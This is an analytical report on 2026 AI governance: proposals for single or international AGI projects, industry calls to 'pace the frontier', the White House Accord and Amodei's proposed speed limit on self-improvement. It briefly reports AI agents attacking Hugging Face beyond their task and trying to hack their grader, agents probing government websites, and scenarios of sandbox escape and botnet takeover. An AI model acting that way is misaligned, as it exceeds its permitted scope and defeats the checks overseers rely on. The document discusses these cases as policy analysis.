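In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI before anyone else. Its specific proposals were to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and the highest priority for their supplies, rather than to create the single government laboratory that the name suggests. Congress could adopt these proposals without merging any companies.

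In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped the military importance of superintelligence. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors, and their best researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that a government with courts, elections and a military chain of command was better suited to control such a weapon than a chief executive.

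The Anthropic case partly supports his faith in courts, since a judge suspended most of the government's measures within weeks. But she could act only because an independent company had the money and the motive to sue. If the head of a government project refused to help with mass surveillance, the president could dismiss them, and secrecy rules might keep them from telling anyone why.

Under other proposals, countries would share a single project. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose 25 member states split the costs of machines that few could afford alone. Demis Hassabis, whose ambitions had alarmed OpenAI's founders, called for a "CERN for AGI" in 2025. The comparison is attractive because CERN does no military work, publishes its results and gives each member state one vote. But a particle collider gives its owners no power over anyone else, so members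 have little reason to fight for control of it. Publishing all AI research would also be reckless if some results helped people build weapons.

### What one project would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one project with having several in terms of racing, security and concentration of power. It describes itself as a rough research note.

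Merging the Western companies would remove most of the racing between them, as Armstrong and colleagues hoped when they recommended encouraging teams to merge. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project could still compete and regulation might restrain separate companies almost as well. A merger would also remove the reasons rivals have to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

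Merging the American companies' AI projects could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling their chips might speed up development, and a longer lead would leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond with a merger of its own. For example, if an American merger saved five months on the way to AGI, a seven-month lead would grow to twelve months with no Chinese response, but shrink to four if a Chinese merger saved eight months. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, and China might try to delay it by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

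A longer lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it to pause. Forethought warns that a project created to beat China might find pausing politically harder. The original Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, which supports this worry.

A single project would be easier to secure in one respect, because spies would have fewer targets. Suppose three companies have similar models, and spies have an independent 20% chance of stealing each one. The chance that they steal at least one is 49%. A single project would therefore be safer even if spies had a 40% chance of success against it, twice their chance against any one company. But it would also be a more valuable target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states than China, which has the skill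 and would have a stronger motive. Forethought also sees no reason why the US government could not protect several companies, but says it lacks expertise on this.

Forethought is most worried about concentrated power, which it expects to grow in three ways:

- **Fewer outsiders could expose abuse.** Rival developers have both the skill to recognise a secretly loyal model and a reason to report it.
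- **The public would have weaker AI.** Competing companies have to sell good models to survive, while a project with no competitors could keep its best models to itself, giving its leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.
- **The project and the government would grow closer.** A president can supervise one project far more closely than five, and each would be less able to resist the other.

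The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that having rival developers does more to expose abuse than to prevent it. The public learned what the Pentagon wanted because Anthropic refused, but the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. If the rivals had merged, the public would have lost that warning, and the government would have been no less able to get what it wanted.

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power. Forethought is much more confident that nobody should be sure either way.

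People who agree about the effects of a merger can still disagree about whether it is worthwhile, because that depends heavily on how likely they think AI takeover is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers put it, and doubts that a merger would reduce this danger much. But suppose a merger cut the risk of takeover by a quarter and added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 8%, the merger removes two points and adds three, so it does harm. If the risk is 40%, the merger removes ten points and adds three, reducing the total risk by seven points.

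Some supporters of a single project say that it will happen anyway, so people should concentrate on designing it well. Forethought agrees that people should work on the design but does not accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one, and competition law discourages monopolies. A government can also get what it needs through contracts, as it does with fighter jets. By December 2026, the Pentagon had put heavy pressure on one company but had not merged any companies.

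### Between one project and many

Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. Several companies could keep competing under rules that bind them all, such as a requirement to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Such rules would go further than the voluntary commitments companies made to the federal government in 2026.

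One of Forethought's suggestions would limit the leading company's advantage by requiring it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power is adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If it grows tenfold a year, rivals can buy the equivalent of the leader's best model from a year ago. If AI-driven research raises the pace to tenfold a month, they can buy the equivalent of last month's best model. Unlike a fixed delay, this rule would keep the gap in ability from widening as progress accelerated. Its drawback is that every sale gives another organisation a powerful model to protect from theft.

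A single project could also carry out only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and then share models close to its best with many private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would keep the most dangerous work in one secure place and still give the public good AI. The weakness, as Forethought recognises, is that the sharing would depend on policy. As a monopoly, the project could stop sharing without losing business to competitors. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful enough.

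Sharing control among several governments might make the rules harder to ignore. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and includes a draft treaty. The conclusion is compatible with Forethought's doubts about a single Western project if the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States controls alone.

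In a podcast about the series, Forethought discusses projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition of countries. It also considers Intelsat as an alternative precedent to CERN. Intelsat was founded in 1964 as an international organisation to run communications satellites as a commercial service. Its American member began with 61% of the votes, but major decisions needed the support of members with at least another 12.5%, so the United States could block any major decision but could not make one alone. A country that leads in AI is more likely to accept such terms than CERN's rule of one vote per member state.

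Votes in a coalition restrain its strongest member only as long as that member needs the others. Satellites were of little use for international calls without foreign ground stations, which Intelsat's other members could withhold. In AI, the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If the United States learned to make both at home, its partners would keep their votes but lose most of their power to enforce them. A coalition without China would also leave the race with China going, and China might see the coalition as a larger version of the project it already feared.

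## The 2026 plans to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, people at competing AI companies began publicly asking for a way to slow down together, which they called "pacing the frontier". Employees asked first, followed by chief executives. In September, the White House produced its own agreement.

### A request for brakes

Employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. By September it had 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

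The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. People can want these tools even if they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, which may explain why so many senior people from rival companies signed the statement.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each person learns that the others see the need, and that the others know this too. This helps in the stag hunt that Grace described, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to. But nobody can tell from a signature what a company is doing in its data centres, and some competitors were barely represented. None of the first twenty names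 on the list works for xAI or a Chinese developer. Sutskever commented that the plan works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He had not supported the best-known earlier proposal, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. He still thinks that pause made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

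That answers only part of the 2023 letter, which also called for time for governments to build better oversight. Work on law and verification did not require more capable models, and three years later the employees' statement still described the necessary tools as missing.

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him because OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet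 through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The technology writer Michael Parekh calls this the testable claim in the essay, and in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) he expects to know within a year whether Amodei was right. Finding out may be harder than that, because Amodei predicted what such agents could do, not that they would do it. A year in which they didn't do it would not prove him wrong. To test the claim, someone would have to run the agents in a sealed copy of a large network.

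### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier developer, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, because it could do so without anyone else's agreement.

According to Parekh, the evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and can examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except that Anthropic can remove passages to protect security, legal or commercial interests, or other parties' confidentiality. The evaluators can say publicly when a removal mattered.

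This arrangement addresses a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where secrecy lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which competitors could not have learned by testing Anthropic's public models. But the report could also lead a competitor that has not agreed to slow down to speed up, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

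Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Even supervisors with legal powers do not always act in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

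### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Amodei prefers to coordinate the pace of AI in democracies through what he calls checkpoints. For example, if a model can break out of the isolated environments that developers commonly use for testing, its developer would have to get its alignment certified before releasing it. He thinks companies could get around limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research more easily than they could get around checkpoints.

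Companies cannot simply agree on such limits among themselves, because American competition law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by three companies to delay their products looks much like a cartel restricting supply, and it may be illegal even if their intentions are good. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

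Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He suggests government mediation and an exemption from competition law. A statute that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the legal problem because the companies would not have to agree on anything. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy would also avoid it if each firm watched the others and adjusted its own speed without any agreement.

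### What his rivals agreed to

Sam Altman had raised a similar idea at a staff meeting before Amodei's essay appeared. He discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, as Siddiqui reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an American-led body to test the most advanced models independently, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026).

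By the evening of 12 September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had publicly agreed to pacing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

The three rivals had endorsed slowing down in principle but had not agreed on how much to slow down. The only firm commitment in Amodei's essay was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, so agreeing with him did not oblige anyone else to delay a model. Developers can support a slowdown without changing their plans, as Musk did when he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year. OpenAI has done more to back Altman's agreement, since it arranged its own embedded assessments in November.

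### How far a lead over China stretches

Amodei does not want American companies to slow down so much that China overtakes them. He therefore combines pacing with tighter restrictions on China's access to American chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing, and on distillation and model theft. As Parekh summarizes it, the pause would last only as long as the American lead.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but Epoch AI and CAISI estimate that the American lead is about seven or eight months. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, American ones could not delay for a full year without falling behind. They could spread a smaller slowdown over a longer period, and Amodei speaks of a window of three to five years. With a seven-month lead, American developers could go about 19% slower than Chinese ones for three years, or about 12% slower for five, before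 the lead ran out.

The assumption that China would keep up its speed is probably too pessimistic. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, through distillation and published research, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. They also do original work, so the actual limit is somewhere between these figures and no limit.

The limit also depends on how bad it would be to lose the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances. These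 are good questions, and they strengthen the case for pacing, because a country can go more slowly if losing a short lead would do it less harm.

An agreement with China would loosen the limit further. Amodei considers four possibilities, in increasing order of ambition.

| Possible agreement with China | Amodei's view of it |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
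| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Just on the edge of possible |
| A full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

He bases the speed limit on SALT, the talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Satellites could count missile launchers, but they cannot show how a company uses its newest AI model. To verify a speed limit, each country might have to let the other's inspectors into its most secret laboratories, or find a technical way to prove what its chips are doing.

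Neither government took up the idea at once. Parekh wrote on 14 September that Washington and Beijing had both handed the decision to slow down back to the companies, and that China acknowledged the risks at the highest level while continuing to release models. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, a quick call could keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The hotline makes a race less dangerous but does not slow it, because it doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's work.

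### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants.

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits for their frontier models, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and supervision by each company's board. For now the Accord is only "morally binding", in the words of webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), so a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the Accord into law.

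The Accord also sets no limit on speed. A company could follow its safety procedures and pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it can. Gan therefore expects the Accord not to slow the race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The lack of a limit also helps explain how Nvidia could take part less than three weeks after its chief executive spoke against slowing down.

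External audits seem the most promising of the four layers, because the auditors' careers do not depend on the company. The board is a weaker check, as the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 showed. If a government later wanted a binding limit on the speed of AI development, it would need people who knew how to inspect a frontier developer, and auditors could learn to do this under the Accord.

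### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles and described what Anthropic was already doing to follow them. The table draws on his essay, Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

| Principle | What companies would have to do | What Anthropic has done so far |
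|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally | Publishes regular risk reports under its own policy |
| Testing and auditing | Let government agencies or third parties test their models | Agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
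| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Keep capabilities from outrunning safety work | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, and says it will wait longer if the work is not finished. Amodei writes that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others will follow. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The pause in general releases will last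 until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

The waiting period is the most original of these ideas. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so a company loses only the extra help from the new one. If the new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait sets the company back about 3 days, and a 90-day wait sets it back 18. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the 14-day wait sets the company back nearly 13 days. The rule therefore delays progress only a little in ordinary times and much more when self-improvement is accelerating rapidly, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

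A waiting period also limits how often AI can improve itself. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year in which one model helps build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's present 14-day rule might not prevent a runaway process, since 26 rounds could be enough for one.

A company might get around the rule by claiming that its new model does not advance the frontier, or that its research is not meant to improve future models. Amodei had said in September that limits on using AI for AI research were easier to game than checkpoints. The speed limit would otherwise depend on each company's honesty, so his law would pair it with embedded evaluators, who could see how researchers were using each model.

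### A floor for the states and a new Congress

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could pass stricter rules in most cases. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the safety law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

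The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, sees growing demand for restrictions on AI development. But Trump can veto a bill, and in September he chose a voluntary accord. The White House has been considering making the Accord binding, which would legally require audits but still let companies develop AI at any speed.

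### A ceiling instead of a speed limit

Later on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal for OpenAI. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and to set shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

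A speed limit that halved every company's pace would keep the leader ahead. Under a ceiling, every company would have to stop at the same level, so the others could catch up while the leader waited. Reaching the ceiling first would bring no lasting advantage, and a ceiling that everyone trusted would remove much of the reason to race. It would also do more than a speed limit to prevent one company from gaining power over the rest.

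The ceiling would be hard to define, however, because AI does not become cleverer than people at everything at once. Claude has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while models still fail at tasks that people find easy. A ceiling based on a model's average ability might permit superhuman hacking skills, and one based on its best ability would already rule out today's models. Altman and Brockman would also have to decide what happens before anyone reaches the ceiling, since it would not stop companies from racing towards it. OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

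### Who gains from a slower race?

Many critics suspect that leading companies support pacing because it would protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf takes Amodei's warnings as a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

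Pacing can prolong the leader's advantage or erase it, depending on how it works. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and both have to go at half speed. The follower now needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell the better model for twice as long. Checkpoints, however, can eliminate the lead. If the leader stops for six months to solve a safety problem and then publishes the solution, the follower catches up after four months, waits two, and resumes work at the same time as the leader.

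Safety rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. If hosting evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 1% of a $2 billion training budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, so most start-ups would be exempt, but one that wanted to reach the frontier would have to meet rules that the existing leaders had helped to write.

Anthropic's conduct since September is evidence against a purely selfish motive. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, but Amodei asked for the reverse. Delaying its own model also gave competitors a chance to catch up. But the delay does not seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, were up about 8% at $98.85 on the morning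 of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but a reputation for caution may help a company that sells to banks and governments.

Karpf objects to self-regulation whatever Amodei's motives are, because even a sincere chief executive answers to shareholders and can end a voluntary promise as easily as he made it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause. Amodei himself asks for a law, so he and Karpf disagree less than the title of Karpf's article suggests. They differ more over what should happen until a law exists. Karpf would trust companies less, while Amodei thinks one company's example can influence the others.

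Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's example does more good than harm. He argues that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, encourages others to race on both. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

### Leaving the laboratories

Some critics want employees to quit rather than wait for their companies to slow down. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to leave the frontier developers. A month earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces Coxon's message, which had 172 million views.

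Altman's discussion of a pause became public three days after that resignation, and Amodei's essay followed a day later. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's new caution to the security incidents and to resignations and warnings from former researchers. Amodei gave other reasons, and a 3,800-word essay takes time to write, so the resignation may have affected the essay's timing more than its content. Still, the resignation probably put more pressure on the companies than another signature on a statement would have.

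The usual reply to Bengio is that the most careful people should stay, because somebody will build the models anyway. If everyone who worried about safety left, the remaining staff would also be less likely to notice misuse or object to it. But this reply can justify staying under almost any conditions, and it resembles the reasoning that led people to keep founding new laboratories. It is more convincing for someone who works on security or oversight than for someone whose job is to make models more capable. Anthropic allows transfers between those kinds of work, so someone there who makes models more capable could move to security or oversight instead of quitting.

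### Do calls to slow down show that there is a race?

Rivals who all say they would slow down if the others did are describing a race, or at least a stag hunt. A company that felt no pressure from competitors could slow down on its own. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

The agreement also counts against the idea that the winner will take everything. A developer that expected to gain permanent control of the future by finishing first would have little reason to accept a limit, unless it feared disaster more than losing. But a developer that wanted to win might also praise restraint, hoping that others would practise it, so what companies give up is better evidence than their public statements.

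Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Part of it may be caution about an untested rule, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer. In either case, Anthropic is willing to do some of what it considers right by itself, and would wait several times as long if every developer had to.

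### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI has paused training at least twice, first in August and again in September. It stopped training its latest models in September after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Both pauses followed incidents, but they may also have helped OpenAI commercially, because it was so short of computing power in September that it temporarily refused new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Anthropic's delay is closer to pacing, since no incident forced it.

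Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. But the delay is small compared with the overall pace of AI. Suppose that research at Anthropic now goes twice as fast as it did without AI's help, roughly as METR found, and that the company makes no progress for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks of the year, it would do what once took 92 weeks, compared with 104 weeks' worth without the delay. It would lose about 12% of the year's progress and still make 77% more than it did in a year without AI's help.

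Google's latest news pointed to faster AI development. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed the progress of its Gemini models to AI helping to improve its own successors, as Constantin notes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

Two companies have delayed particular models, but there is no sign yet that the frontier as a whole is advancing more slowly. A better test will come in January, when Anthropic will know what its competitors did during the six weeks and will have to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training.
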